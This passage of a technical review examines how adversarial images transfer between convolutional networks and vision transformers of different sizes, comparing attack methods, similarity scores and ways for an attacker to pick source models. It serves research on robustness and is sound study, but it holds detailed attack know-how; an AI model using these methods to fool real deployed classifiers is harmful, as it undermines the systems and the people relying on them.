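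Images from a transformer fooled the ordinary ResNets 40% to 44% of the time, so "no transfer" is wrong as a general statement about the two families, even if random noise of the same strength would account for some of the errors. Mahmood and colleagues call transfer between transformers and BiT networks "extremely low". That is true from BiT to the transformers in the table, where the rate is 8% to 10%, but the rate from the transformers to BiT is 27% to 41%.

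The asymmetry, barely visible at one grey level, is now clear. Images made on ViT-B fool ResNet-50 44.0% of the time, while images made on ResNet-50 fool ViT-B 23.8% of the time. Aldahdooh and colleagues found the same asymmetry with attacks that only query the network and use no gradients, so it isn't just a side effect of how gradients flow through a transformer. They suggest that images made on a convolutional network mostly disturb local detail, to which transformers are less sensitive. Their frequency analysis of example images fits this, with changes made on a ResNet concentrated in the low frequencies and changes made on a transformer spread over the whole spectrum.

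Size has a much weaker effect in this matrix. The gap between the two transfer directions is 1.8 points for ViT-L and ViT-B, 2.7 for ResNet-152 and ResNet-50, and 3.1 for the two BiT networks. With 1,000 images, each rate is uncertain by about 1 to 1.4 points, so none of the gaps is convincing alone, although transfer is higher from the larger model to the smaller one in all three pairs.

ViT-B and ViT-L are practically equal as sources. They differ by less than a point against each of the four convolutional networks, and ViT-L is ahead against only one. ResNet-152 is a slightly better source than ResNet-50 against the two transformers and BiT-152x4, by 2 to 3 points, and slightly worse against BiT-50x1. The ResNet results are closer to what Liu and colleagues found in 2016 than to the advantage for shallow ResNets that Wu and colleagues reported in 2018.

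Image size also affected transfer. Mahmood and colleagues tested a second ViT-L that takes images of 512 by 512 pixels. Adversarial images made with it fooled ResNet-50 only 28.4% of the time, compared with 43.7% for those made with the 224-pixel version. Resizing the images between resolutions may have weakened the attack.

The same study also covers CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, with a budget of about 8 grey levels. The direction gaps there are less orderly:

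| Pair | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L and ViT-B | −10.5 | −4.9 | 1.8 |
| BiT-101x3 (ImageNet: 152x4) and BiT-50x1 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-164 (ImageNet: 152) and ResNet-56 (ImageNet: 50) | −3.6 | 5.6 | 2.7 |

On CIFAR, images made on the smaller transformer, ViT-B, fooled the larger one, ViT-L, more often than the reverse. A control experiment suggests this is partly because the attack worked less well on ViT-L itself. Mahmood and colleagues trained a second copy of each CIFAR network and attacked one copy with images made on the other. On CIFAR-10, these images fooled the other copy 99.6% of the time for ViT-B but only 89.6% for ViT-L. ViT-L also kept 5.9% accuracy under a direct momentum attack, while ViT-B kept 0.3%. If images made on ViT-L sometimes fail even against ViT-L, they are less likely to fool other networks, and a longer attack might fix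 this.

### What widened ResNets can tell us about width

Extra width seems to make a ResNet somewhat more robust to direct attacks. The cleanest comparison is between ResNet-101x1 and the wider ResNet-101x3, which have the same number of layers. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked each directly with PGD at one grey level, the wider network kept more of its accuracy at every pretraining size: 7.3% against 2.0% with 1.3 million images, 14.4% against 10.5% with 12.8 million, and 19.5% against 8.1% with 300 million. It was also more accurate on clean images, but only by 3 to 4 points.

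The experiments don't isolate the effect of size on transfer, because they never test images made on one ResNet against another. In the cross-family pairs, the transformer changes along with the ResNet's width. ResNet-101x1 is paired with ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101x3 with ViT-L/16, so any difference between the two rows could come from either network. The ResNets with 50 and 152 layers differ in both width and depth, and the transformers paired with them also use larger patches.

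The BiT networks tested by Mahmood and colleagues come closer to showing how a target's size affects transfer. Transfer rates to BiT-152x4 were between 24% and 28% for every source, while those to BiT-50x1 ranged from 28% to 55%. Adversarial images made on ResNet-50 fooled BiT-50x1 55.3% of the time and BiT-152x4 24.4% of the time. But BiT-152x4 has three times the layers, four times the width and 42 times the parameters of BiT-50x1, so width may explain only part of the difference.

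BiT-152x4 was also the weaker source on ImageNet. Its images fooled ResNet-50 15.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for images from BiT-50x1. On CIFAR-10, however, the larger BiT-101x3 was a better source than BiT-50x1 against all six networks outside their family. For widened ResNets, there is fairly good evidence that large networks are harder targets, but mixed evidence on whether they are better or worse sources.

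The additive model of source strength, vulnerability and affinity also fails here for the BiT pair. With the ordinary ResNets and the two 224-pixel transformers as third networks, it predicts a direction gap of 12 to 21 points on ImageNet, but the measured gap is 3.1. For ViT-L and ViT-B, it predicts a gap of 0.1 to 4.7 points, and the measured gap is 1.8. The BiT failure may reflect a peculiarity of BiT-50x1, which is easy to fool with images from ResNets and transformers but resists images from the larger BiT network.

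### Larger transformers as targets

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) mainly studied transformers as sources in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, but their targets included transformers of two sizes. Images made on VGG-19 with momentum at ε = 16 changed ViT-Small's label 28.4% of the time and ViT-Large's 12.8% of the time. For images made on MNASNet, a small convolutional network for phones, the rates were 40.6% and 18.9%. Neither source is a transformer, so sharing an architecture with the source can't explain why ViT-Small was fooled more than twice as often as ViT-Large.

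Aldahdooh and colleagues, who tested transformers of 8, 12 and 24 blocks with 1,000 ImageNet images, also report that transfer within the transformer family weakens as the networks grow. They conclude that extra attention blocks protect against transferred images but not against direct attacks. Their 8-block and 12-block networks have the same token length, so they differ almost only in depth. Mahmood and colleagues' matrix shows the same pattern with smaller differences. Adversarial images made on ResNets fooled ViT-L 4 to 5 points less often than ViT-B.

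### Tiny, Small and Base as sources

With ordinary attacks, a larger transformer is generally not a better source of transferable adversarial images. Naseer and colleagues tested this with DeiT networks, vision transformers designed to train well on ImageNet without a huge extra dataset. The Tiny, Small and Base versions have 5, 22 and 86 million parameters. They used 5,000 validation images, a perturbation budget of 16 and, for the many-step attacks, ten steps. They measured the transfer rate as the percentage of images whose predicted label changed.

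The left half of the table covers ordinary attacks, and the right half, marked "adapted", covers the same attacks after a change described below. "Resizing" means that the attacker also randomly shrinks and pads the image before most of the gradient computations.

| Target | Attack | Tiny | Small | Base | Tiny, adapted | Small, adapted | Base, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | FGSM | 37.1 | 31.0 | 31.6 | 39.8 | 43.9 | 45.7 |
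| ResNet-152 | PGD | 24.0 | 25.0 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 38.9 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-152 | Momentum | 45.6 | 45.1 | 44.7 | 54.0 | 61.7 | 70.2 |
| ResNet-152 | Momentum, resizing | 68.3 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 70.8 | 81.3 | 84.9 |
| ViT-L | FGSM | 44.4 | 36.4 | 30.5 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| ViT-L | PGD | 35.7 | 37.8 | 34.1 | 58.6 | 60.9 | 56.9 |
| ViT-L | Momentum | 63.8 | 63.4 | 57.5 | 79.1 | 84.3 | 81.3 |
| ViT-L | Momentum, resizing | 62.0 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 67.6 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

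Under ordinary attacks, DeiT-Tiny is at least as good a source as DeiT-Base in seven of the eight rows, with a seventeenth of the parameters. The exception is PGD against ResNet-152, where Base leads by 1.6 points. Naseer and colleagues motivate their work with the momentum attack, under which transfer falls as the source grows. From Tiny to Base, it falls by 6.4 points against ViT-L but only 0.9 points against ResNet-152. The smaller drop could be noise, since with 5,000 images each rate is uncertain by about 0.7 points.

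They asked whether this weakness comes from the features that large transformers learn or from the attacks. Wu and colleagues' results with averaged gradients had raised a similar question about deep ResNets.

### Attacks adapted to transformers

An ordinary attack on a transformer computes the loss from the class token after the last block. But every block outputs a class token of the same length, so the final classifier can read any of them. If f₁ to fₙ are the blocks and g is the classifier, then the transformer contains n classifiers:

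Fₖ(x) = g( fₖ( … f₁(x) ) ), for k = 1 to n

The adapted attack searches for a change within the budget that raises L(F₁(x), y) + … + L(Fₙ(x), y), the summed loss of n networks taken from a single transformer. Naseer and colleagues call this a self-ensemble. Attacks on several networks at once usually transfer better than attacks on one.

A DeiT's classifier is trained only on the class token from the last block, so it has almost no accuracy when applied to class tokens from the first six blocks. Naseer and colleagues therefore added a small module after each block. The module arranges the 196 patch tokens back into a 14-by-14 grid, runs a convolutional block over it, averages the result into one vector, and adds that vector to a linearly transformed class token. They froze the original network and trained only these modules, for one pass over the ImageNet training set. This took less than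 a day on one GPU, even for DeiT-Base.

Adaptation has a large effect on the ranking by size. Against ResNet-152, the order from weakest to strongest source becomes Tiny, Small, Base under all four attacks, with Base 6 to 16 points ahead of Tiny. Adaptation added 14 to 26 points to Base and 3 to 11 to Tiny. Base also beat Small in all 16 combinations of four attacks and four convolutional targets, but Small beat Base in 13 of the 20 combinations with the five transformer targets. Once the attack uses all of a transformer's blocks, a wider transformer is thus the better source against convolutional networks, but against other transformers Small does at least as well as Base.

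The order of the models changes even without the extra modules, which were trained on the ImageNet training set and so arguably mean the attacker is no longer using the same source. With the self-ensemble alone, which targets the intermediate blocks, PGD attacks transferred to ResNet-152 at rates of 24.6% from Tiny, 27.7% from Small and 32.8% from Base. Adding the modules widens Base's lead.

The same pattern appeared in object detection. Naseer and colleagues tested the images on DETR, a detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. DETR scored 38.5 on a standard detection measure before the attack. Momentum images from Tiny, Small and Base reduced the score to 24.0, 23.7 and 22.9, and the adapted versions reduced it to 19.7, 19.0 and 16.9. Images from Base, the largest source, lowered the score most in both cases, and adaptation widened Base's lead over Tiny from 1.1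 to 2.8 points.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, changed the gradient itself. In an attention step, the network first computes a table of weights A, which fixes how much each token takes from every other token, and then applies it to the tokens Z:

A = softmax( (Z·W_Q)(Z·W_K)ᵀ / √d )

Z′ = A · (Z·W_V)

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned, and d is the length of the vectors that the network compares. A small change in Z alters the output Z′ both through the tokens that A mixes and through A itself. Pay No Attention, the attack of Wei and colleagues, treats A as a constant, which removes its part of the gradient. They reason that the attention weights are specific to one network, so an image that exploits them won't transfer to others.

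They combined this with PatchOut, which changes only a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step, and with a term that rewards larger overall changes. With ViT-B/16 as the source, ε = 16 and ten steps, average success rose as follows, in percent:

| Attack from ViT-B/16 | Other transformers | Convolutional networks | Adversarially trained convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary many-step attack | 27.0 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
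| PatchOut only | 34.9 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
| Pay No Attention only | 42.5 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Both, with the added term | 59.2 | 36.2 | 23.9 |

Wei and colleagues divided the 12 attention layers of ViT-B/16 into three groups of four and let the gradient through every combination of groups. The more attention layers the gradient passed through, the worse the images transferred. They did not compare models of different sizes. But if each attention layer adds detail to the gradient that is specific to the source model, an ordinary attack should lose more transferability on a 24-block ViT-L than on a 12-block ViT-B, and skipping the attention gradients should help more on the ViT-L. Comparing two transformers that differ only in depth could test this.

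They also found a limit to the self-ensemble. Some transformers, including two of their four sources, PiT-B and Visformer-S, have few class tokens or none. Averaged over all four sources, the self-ensemble without its extra modules fooled Inception-v3 18.4% of the time, against 17.9% for the ordinary attack. The gains that Naseer and colleagues reported for larger transformers may therefore be specific to designs like DeiT, where a class token passes through every block.

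### Cross-family transfer with current attacks

More recent attacks transfer much better between the two families. In the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, with ε = 16 throughout, images made on ResNet-50 with the plain many-step attack fooled a ViT 7.5% of the time. Adding momentum raised the rate to 14.5%, and also resizing the image raised it to 27.5%. OPS, the strongest method that alters the image during the attack, computes gradients over many transformed and randomly disturbed versions of the image and reached 90.6%. The choice of attack alone therefore changed the rate by 83 points.

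In attacks from a ViT to ResNet-50, the combination of Pay No Attention and PatchOut reached 47.3%, and the method of Naseer and colleagues, which used its own modified transformer as the source, reached 48.9%. The best transformer-specific attack, LL2S, reached 76.8% against ResNet-50 and 90.1% against VGG-16. It exploits the redundancy of transformers by dropping some attention weights and shuffling the attention heads, among other changes.

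These rates no longer show the asymmetry that every study in 2021 found. Images made on ResNet-50 with the best image-altering attack now fool the ViT more often than images made on the ViT with the best transformer-specific attack fool ResNet-50, but the two attacks differ too much for this to be a fair test of direction. The benchmark has only one plain ViT, so it can't show whether the ordering of Tiny, Small and Base that Naseer and colleagues found would hold under LL2S. Both methods derive several versions of a network from one source, and in the 2021 tests the largest DeiT gained most from this.

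## Transfer among 69 and 48 modern classifiers

The transfer matrices described so far cover at most 18 classifiers, and most cover fewer than ten. Two later studies compared many more, using timm, a public library of pretrained image classifiers. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, attacked 69 classifiers to find out which ones resemble each other. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, attacked 48 to find out how an attacker should choose a source. Both collections contain several designs in more than one size, though neither group set out to study size.

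### A similarity score built from transfer rates

Hwang and colleagues start from the idea that two networks with similar weaknesses will fall for each other's adversarial images. For two networks M and N, they take the images that both classify correctly and attack each network on all of them. If r(M→N) is the percentage of M's adversarial images that N misclassifies, their score is

SAT(M, N) = ln( max{ εₛ, [r(M→N) + r(N→M)] / 2 } )

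SAT stands for similarity by attack transferability. The small constant εₛ only keeps the logarithm finite when nothing transfers. If every image transferred both ways, the score would be ln 100, or about 4.6. Raising e to the score gives the average transfer rate as a percentage, so a score of 3 means about 20%.

The attack was PGD with 50 steps and ε = 8, on 5,000 validation images. To check sampling noise, Hwang and colleagues drew ten sets of 5,000 images and measured one pair of networks on each. The average rate had a standard deviation of 0.77 points. On eight of the networks they also replaced PGD with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, and the scores from the two attacks had a correlation of 0.98.

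The comparison included only classifiers with a top-1 accuracy between 79% and 83%, so that large differences in accuracy wouldn't distort it. It also excluded networks trained on extra data, those with unusually small or large input images, and those trained by distillation, which means learning to imitate another network's outputs.

### Architecture, training recipe and random seed

A low score between two networks could come from differences in their designs or their training. To compare these causes, Hwang and colleagues trained 21 copies of ResNet-50 and 16 of ViT-Small that differed only in their random starting weights. Another 28 ResNet-50s and 9 ViT-Smalls had randomly chosen learning rates and weight decay. The researchers also gathered 22 ResNet-50s and 7 ViT-Smalls with quite different training recipes, some of which used unlabelled photographs or heavier distortion of the training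 images.

| What differs | ResNet-50: score | Rate (%) | ViT-Small: score | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4.23 | 69 | 4.21 | 67 |
| Learning rate and weight decay | 4.05 | 57 | 4.22 | 68 |
| Training recipe | 3.27 | 26 | 3.44 | 31 |

The average score across all pairs of the 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15%. Percentages converted from average scores probably slightly understate the ordinary average rates, because averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, which is never above the ordinary average.

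Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture separates networks more than training does. They acknowledge, however, that the 69 networks also differ in their training, so the effect of architecture alone is smaller than the drop from 69% to 15%. Changing only the training recipe takes ResNet-50 from 69% to 26%, but the recipes in that test varied more than those of the 69 networks, which were trained without extra data or distillation.

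This matters for comparisons of size, because public networks of different sizes often come with different training recipes. The ResNet-50 among the 69 classifies at least 79% of images correctly, whereas the one that Benz and colleagues attacked reached 76.5%, so the two were almost certainly trained differently. A study that takes its small network from one collection and its large network from another may be measuring the effect of training recipes rather than size.

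The top row also gives a realistic upper limit on transfer. At ε = 8, adversarial images made on one ResNet-50 fool another that differs only in its starting weights about two times in three, so the rate between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 is unlikely to be much higher.

### Ranking 13 components

To find out which parts of a design matter, Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components, such as its normalisation, activation function and type of first layer. They noted which components differed between each pair of networks, then fitted a gradient boosting regressor to predict the pair's score from these differences. This kind of model is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They measured a component's importance by shuffling its values among the pairs and recording how much worse the predictions became.

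The base architecture mattered most for transfer. The networks were convolutional networks, transformers, hybrids of the two, MLP-Mixers (which mix patches with plain layers instead of attention) or designs found by automated search. The design of the first layer and the size of the input image mattered about as much as normalisation, activation function and the presence of attention. Depthwise convolutions, which MobileNets use to reduce computation, made almost no difference.

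The 13 components don't include depth, width or parameter count, so the ranking doesn't show how important size is relative to them. Its finer distinctions are also uncertain because components often occur together. For example, all ten networks that Hwang and colleagues label as plain transformers use both layer normalisation and the GeLU activation function. When components always change together, a regressor can divide importance among them in many ways that predict equally well.

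### Where different sizes of one design fall

The best evidence on size in this study comes from its clusters. Hwang and colleagues treated the 69 networks as points joined by links, with the score as the strength of each link, and used spectral clustering to divide them into ten groups with strong links inside and weak links between. These are the designs that appear in more than one size:

| Networks | What differs | Clusters |
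|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | depth | both in 6 |
| ResNet-V2-50 and ResNet-V2-101 | depth | both in 6 |
| ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50 | width | both in 6 |
| DeiT-S and DeiT-B | width | both in 1 |
| PiT-S and PiT-B | mainly width | both in 3 |
| XCiT-T12 and XCiT-M24 | depth, width, patch size | both in 3 |
| ResMLP-S24 and ResMLP-B24 | width, patch size | 1 and 2 |
| ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/32 | width, patch size | 1 and 9 |

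Six of the eight pairs share a cluster, whereas two networks picked at random would do so about 10% of the time, given the cluster sizes. Doubling the depth of a ResNet or the width of a DeiT therefore leaves it grouped with others of its family. The matrix of 18 networks from 2018 had shown the same grouping by family, but at a budget so large that most of the cells within a family were close to 100%.

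In both pairs that fall into different clusters, the patch size changes along with the width. ResMLP-S24 uses 16-pixel patches and ResMLP-B24 uses 8-pixel patches. ViT-B/32 uses 32-pixel patches and falls in a cluster made up almost entirely of convolutional networks. DeiT-B has the same number of blocks and the same token length as ViT-B/32, yet it shares a cluster with DeiT-S, which has a quarter as many parameters as DeiT-B. The larger patches, or some difference in training, seem to have separated ViT-B/32 from DeiT-B more than the fourfold difference in parameters separated DeiT-S from DeiT-B.

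Similarly, ResNet-50 and the standard ResNet-101 are in the same cluster, but a second ResNet-101 is in cluster 9, despite having the same depth as the standard one. The second ResNet-101 comes from another library and begins with three small convolutions instead of one large one.

Some of the clusters may partly reflect input size. When two networks take images of different sizes, Hwang and colleagues resize the adversarial image, which can weaken it. Eighteen of the 69 networks take images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 16 of these make up all of clusters 4, 5 and 10. These networks also share design features, so resizing may not be the main reason they cluster together, but the study can't separate the two effects.

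### What the averaging hides

The score is the same in both directions by construction. An average rate of 15% could mean 15% each way, or 25% one way and 5% the other. In the additive model of source strength A, vulnerability V and affinity C, the average of the two directions is

[r(M→N) + r(N→M)] / 2 = C(M, N) + ½ · [A(M) + V(M)] + ½ · [A(N) + V(N)]

The score does not distinguish large-to-small from small-to-large transfer. It also isn't a pure measure of similarity, because two networks that are both easy to fool will look similar even if they have little in common. Still, it seems to capture some real similarity. When Hwang and colleagues averaged the outputs of pairs of networks, the pairs with lower scores tended to correct more of each other's errors (a correlation of −0.32 over 2,346 pairs).

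One of their side experiments gives a rough idea of how much the averaging hides. To save computation on a new network, they tried a one-way score that counts only the images made on the new network. It had a correlation of 0.82 with the two-way score. That is less impressive than it sounds, since the one-way rate is half of the two-way average. Suppose that rates in the two directions vary equally and have a correlation of ρ with each other. The correlation between one direction and the average of both is then

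√( (1 + ρ) / 2 )

This would be 0.71 even if the directions were unrelated. A value of 0.82 implies that ρ is about 0.34. The calculation is approximate because it ignores the logarithm in the score, but it suggests that how well M's images fool N only weakly predicts how well N's images fool M.

The accuracy band also excludes most of the networks on which the earlier claims about size rest. VGG-16, at 72% to 73% accuracy, falls below it, as does the full-width MobileNet of 2018, at 71%. The collection has no DenseNet and no ResNet with 18 or 34 layers. The rule against extra data excludes the largest transformers, which Google pretrained on JFT-300M. And since accuracy tends to rise with size, a band four points wide limits how much two members of one family can differ in size. ResNet-101, for example, has less than twice the parameters of ResNet-50. The clusters therefore support only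 the conclusion that moderate changes in size matter less than changes in design. They provide little evidence about how well adversarial images made on a ResNet-18 would transfer to a ViT-Large.

### Measuring transfer by distortion

Maho and colleagues object to the transfer rate as a measure. In their example, one network is hard to fool and another is easy. An attack on the hard network has to make large changes, which will fool the easy one whatever their direction. The transfer rate is then high, even though the source may have pointed the attack in a poor direction. From the easy network to the hard one, the rate is low because the changes are small.

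They therefore use the attack on the source only to obtain a direction. Starting from the original image, they move along this direction until the target makes a mistake, and record the distortion at that point as a root mean square deviation, the unit that Liu and colleagues used in 2016. Maho and colleagues then compare the result with two other attacks on the same target. One is a direct attack that uses the target's own gradient. The other sees only the target's labels and searches for a small change with 2,000 queries. With D for the average distortion over the test images, the score for source s and target t comes to

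T(s, t) = (D_query − D_transfer) / (D_query − D_direct)

A score of 1 means that the transferred image needs no more distortion than a direct attack, 0 means that it needs as much as the query attack, and a negative score means that it needs more. For one target, a small version of the transformer CoaT-Lite, the direct attack fooled the classifier on half the images at a distortion of 0.19, and the query attack did so at 9.7. If these were the average distortions, a transfer attack that needed 5 would score about 0.5, and one that needed 15 would score about −0.56.

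The score is useful for questions about size because it measures transfer relative to each target's own vulnerability, so an easy target no longer makes every source look better. It also hardly depends on the budget, as Maho and colleagues confirmed with ε = 4, 8 and 16. It is somewhat less realistic, because finding the point where the target errs takes a few queries to the target.

They computed the score for all 2,304 source-target pairs of 48 networks, including each network paired with itself, on 100 images that every network classified correctly. Of these networks, 47 came from timm and one was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They ran three attacks designed for transfer. The most effective, which they call DI, relies on random resizing. The other two were TAIG, which averages gradients along a path, and DWP, which attacks many slightly pruned copies of the source.

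Most scores were negative. When Maho and colleagues left out sources with the same architecture as the target, a randomly chosen source averaged −0.16 with DI. So an attacker who picks a public network at random and uses its gradient would do slightly worse, on average, than one who ignores public networks and queries the target 2,000 times.

### Choosing a source for an unknown target

The best source for each image averaged 0.52, so the choice of source matters a great deal. Maho and colleagues propose a way to make it, called FiT, which multiplies two quantities:

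FiT(s, t, x) = ModSim(s, t) × TransQ(s, x)

ModSim is the similarity between source and target. To measure it, the attacker sends 200 ordinary photographs to the target and checks how closely its labels agree with the source's. TransQ is the quality of the source s for a particular image x. The attacker computes the adversarial direction on s, tests it on the other networks in their own collection, and takes the inverse of the average distortion needed to fool them, all without contacting the target. For each image, the attacker uses the source with the highest product of ModSim and TransQ.

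| How the attacker picks the source | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| FiT | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Quality on other networks (TransQ) | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Similarity to the target (ModSim) | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| At random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| Success rate on other networks | −0.21 | −0.24 | −1.14 |

Picking the most similar network beats picking at random by 0.24 to 0.34. Quality on other networks helps more, and once the attacker knows it, similarity adds only 0.02 or 0.03. In the additive model, a source's general strength, A(s), seems to be a better guide than its affinity with the target, C(s, t). However, the comparison favours quality because ModSim picks one source for all images, while TransQ can pick a different one for each image, and a single source was the best choice for only about 60% of images.

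The bottom row shows that choosing a source by its ordinary transfer rate, meaning how often its images fooled the attacker's other networks, did no better than chance. This agrees with Maho and colleagues' argument that a high rate can come from large changes to the image instead of a good direction. The problem is probably milder in matrices where every source uses up the same budget.

Attacking three well-chosen sources together raised the score with DI to 0.64, compared with 0.43 for three random sources. Against XCiT-Nano, a very small transformer, three sources picked by FiT scored 0.56, while twenty random sources scored 0.47.

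### Whether the source's size or accuracy predicts success

Maho and colleagues didn't test this, although their collection of networks would suit it. It has at least three from nearly every design, including ConViTs in tiny, small and base versions, DenseNets with 121, 161 and 169 layers, and MixNets in three sizes. They show the full matrix only as a heatmap and describe a few extremes.

Those extremes don't suggest a simple rule. DPN-68b, the shallowest of the three dual-path networks, which combine the shortcuts of ResNets with the dense connections of DenseNets, was always a bad source. Images from a small PiT, a transformer that shrinks its grid of tokens as it goes deeper, transferred well to every target. The ResNets were fairly easy targets, while ConViT-Tiny was among the hardest despite being the smallest of its family, so small networks aren't always easier to fool. ConViT-Tiny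 may have been hard to fool because of its family, since transformers had already proved hard to fool with images from convolutional networks.

The PiT whose images transfer so widely was distilled, meaning it was trained to imitate another network. Transformers are often distilled from a convolutional teacher, so this one may have learned traits of both transformers and convolutional networks. That would explain the wide transfer, but Maho and colleagues don't examine this possibility.

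The source model most similar in design to the target does not always transfer best. Adversarial images made on EfficientNet-B0 fooled MixNet-Large more often than those made on MixNet-Medium, even though the two MixNets differ mainly in size. Images made on ConViTs transferred exceptionally well to Twins, a transformer family with a very different layout.

Work on training methods also suggests that a generally strong source can beat one similar to the target. Zhang and colleagues made adversarial images on ResNet-18s and tested them on VGG-16s trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods. For every target, the best source was a ResNet-18 trained with the regulariser SAM and a penalty on large input gradients, rather than the ResNet-18 trained in the same way as the target.

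The source's own robustness may not predict much about transfer either. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. The researchers used each one as the source for nine attacks on the other defended classifiers. They concluded that a source's robustness is not a significant factor in how well its images transfer. But with only ten sources, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to pass the usual significance test, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

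### Comparing what happens inside the networks

Measuring transfer rates takes a lot of computation, and for an unknown target it is impossible to do in advance. A similarity measure that predicted them with less computation would be useful. The most popular candidate is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers feed the same images to two networks and record which images produce similar activations in a chosen layer of each. CKA measures how similar the two patterns are on a scale from 0 to 1.

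Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared the CKA similarity of 20 convolutional networks with the transfer of adversarial images between them under 14 attack settings. Similarity fell as the difference in the number of layers grew, and the scores lay in a narrow range, from 0.32 to 0.57. Four kinds of correlation coefficient showed no consistent link between similarity and transfer. Some source models, such as AlexNet and the VGGs, showed a possible correlation, while the ResNets and RegNets showed none.

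A decision tree did much better on some attacks, predicting 96% of transfer rates to within one percentage point for targeted attacks that only query the network. But Klause and Bunzel gave the tree the number of layers in each network along with the similarity scores, and they split the data by pairs of networks, so the same network could appear in both training and test data. The tree could have identified each target from its number of layers and predicted its usual rate. The transfer rates also varied little, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Klause and Bunzel couldn't determine what the accurate predictions were based on.

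They also conclude that small networks are better sources and large networks are easier targets, which would mean that images transfer better from small to large. AlexNet was the best source in 8 of the 14 settings, while the large RegNetX-32GF was the worst source in 8 and the easiest target in all 14. But in 2018, Wu and colleagues found that images transferred better from the larger network to the smaller one in every ImageNet pair they tested.

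These figures deserve caution. C&W and DeepFool, the attacks that make the smallest changes, have average transfer rates of 92% or 93%, although C&W transferred worst in the tests by Su and colleagues. The one-step attack usually transfers well, but here it averages only 64%. Many transferred attacks also appear to succeed more often than direct attacks, which average 87%. The ranking of targets broadly follows their ordinary accuracy, with AlexNet and SqueezeNet at the bottom, then the VGGs, and the deeper ResNets near the top.

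One would expect that pattern if the transfer figures measured the targets' remaining accuracy rather than the attacks' success, and both conclusions about size would then reverse. But this reading doesn't explain the 87% for direct attacks, which should leave almost no accuracy. Klause and Bunzel give neither the perturbation budget nor the number of images, so it remains unclear what the figures measure, and their results are poor evidence about how size affects transfer.

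Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, nevertheless build on CKA. They propose that a company test a new classifier with at least one source that is highly similar to it (about 0.55 or more) and one that is much less similar (about 0.35 or less). Using varied sources is sensible, but they report no experiment. Similarity among Klause and Bunzel's networks had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so both thresholds are two standard deviations from the mean and few sources would qualify.

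CKA may work better for attacks on a network's internal activations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that such attacks transferred between models whose internal geometry was very similar, as measured by CKA and cosine similarity. The experiments used language models and models that connect an image encoder to a language model, not ImageNet classifiers, and the paper leaves the effect of model scale to future work.

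### Comparing gradients

Gradients are more directly connected to transfer, as the formula of Demontis and colleagues shows. A later theoretical result also favours measures that bear directly on the attack. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) derived an upper bound on how badly an attack can do against unseen targets. The bound depends on the loss at the sources, how flat that loss is around the adversarial image, and a distance between the source and target models. They designed this distance to count only differences that matter to adversarial images. Two networks could therefore differ in many ways that a general measure like CKA would detect but that would not hinder transfer.

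When one measures the gradients also matters. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) studied why random resizing, the technique in the DI attack, helps some sources and hurts others. It compared the signs of the source's and target's gradients with and without resizing, over eight pairs of networks and 500 ImageNet images. At the unaltered image, the change in agreement did not identify which images' outcomes resizing would flip (an association of 0.02). Averaged over the attack's ten steps, the change in agreement had the same direction as the change in transfer rate on all eight pairs. Its association with individual outcomes rose to 0.22, which is still weak for any single image. The measurement also requires the target's gradient at every step, so it can help explain transfer, but an attacker without access to the target can't use it.

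Gradient comparisons also suggest that robust training can matter more than both architecture and size. *RobustBlack* (2024) computed the cosine similarity between source and target gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust sources than to those of ordinary sources, even when the robust source and target had very different architectures and sizes.

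## Small sources against large targets, with and without adversarial training

The two big collections of modern classifiers contained many small and large networks, but neither study reported how well the small ones fool the large ones. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) measured this directly in *Defense That Attacks*, where they made every adversarial image on a small network and tested it mostly on much larger ones. Their main question was whether adversarial training makes a classifier a better source for attacks on others.

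### Four small sources, mostly large targets

Awad and colleagues assembled 36 architectures, each in a standard version with weights from a public library and a version that they trained adversarially. Testing all 72 models against each other would have taken too much computation, so they chose four small sources: MobileNetV2 (3.5 million parameters), EfficientNet-B0 (5.3 million), ViT-Tiny (5.7 million) and DenseNet-121 (8.1 million). Seven of the eight target architectures have between 20 and 119 million parameters, and the eighth, MobileNetV3-Large, has 5.5 million.

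They used 2,000 validation photographs, two from each category, and a budget of ε = 16. Their attack, Momentum Integrated Gradients (MIG), averages the source's gradient over 20 copies of the image ranging from almost black to full brightness and multiplies the average by the image's pixel values. It uses the result in place of the plain gradient in a multi-step attack with momentum.

Awad and colleagues report the target's remaining accuracy over all 2,000 images, including those that it gets wrong anyway, so each figure needs the target's accuracy on unaltered images beside it. For standard sources and standard targets, the accuracies in percent were:

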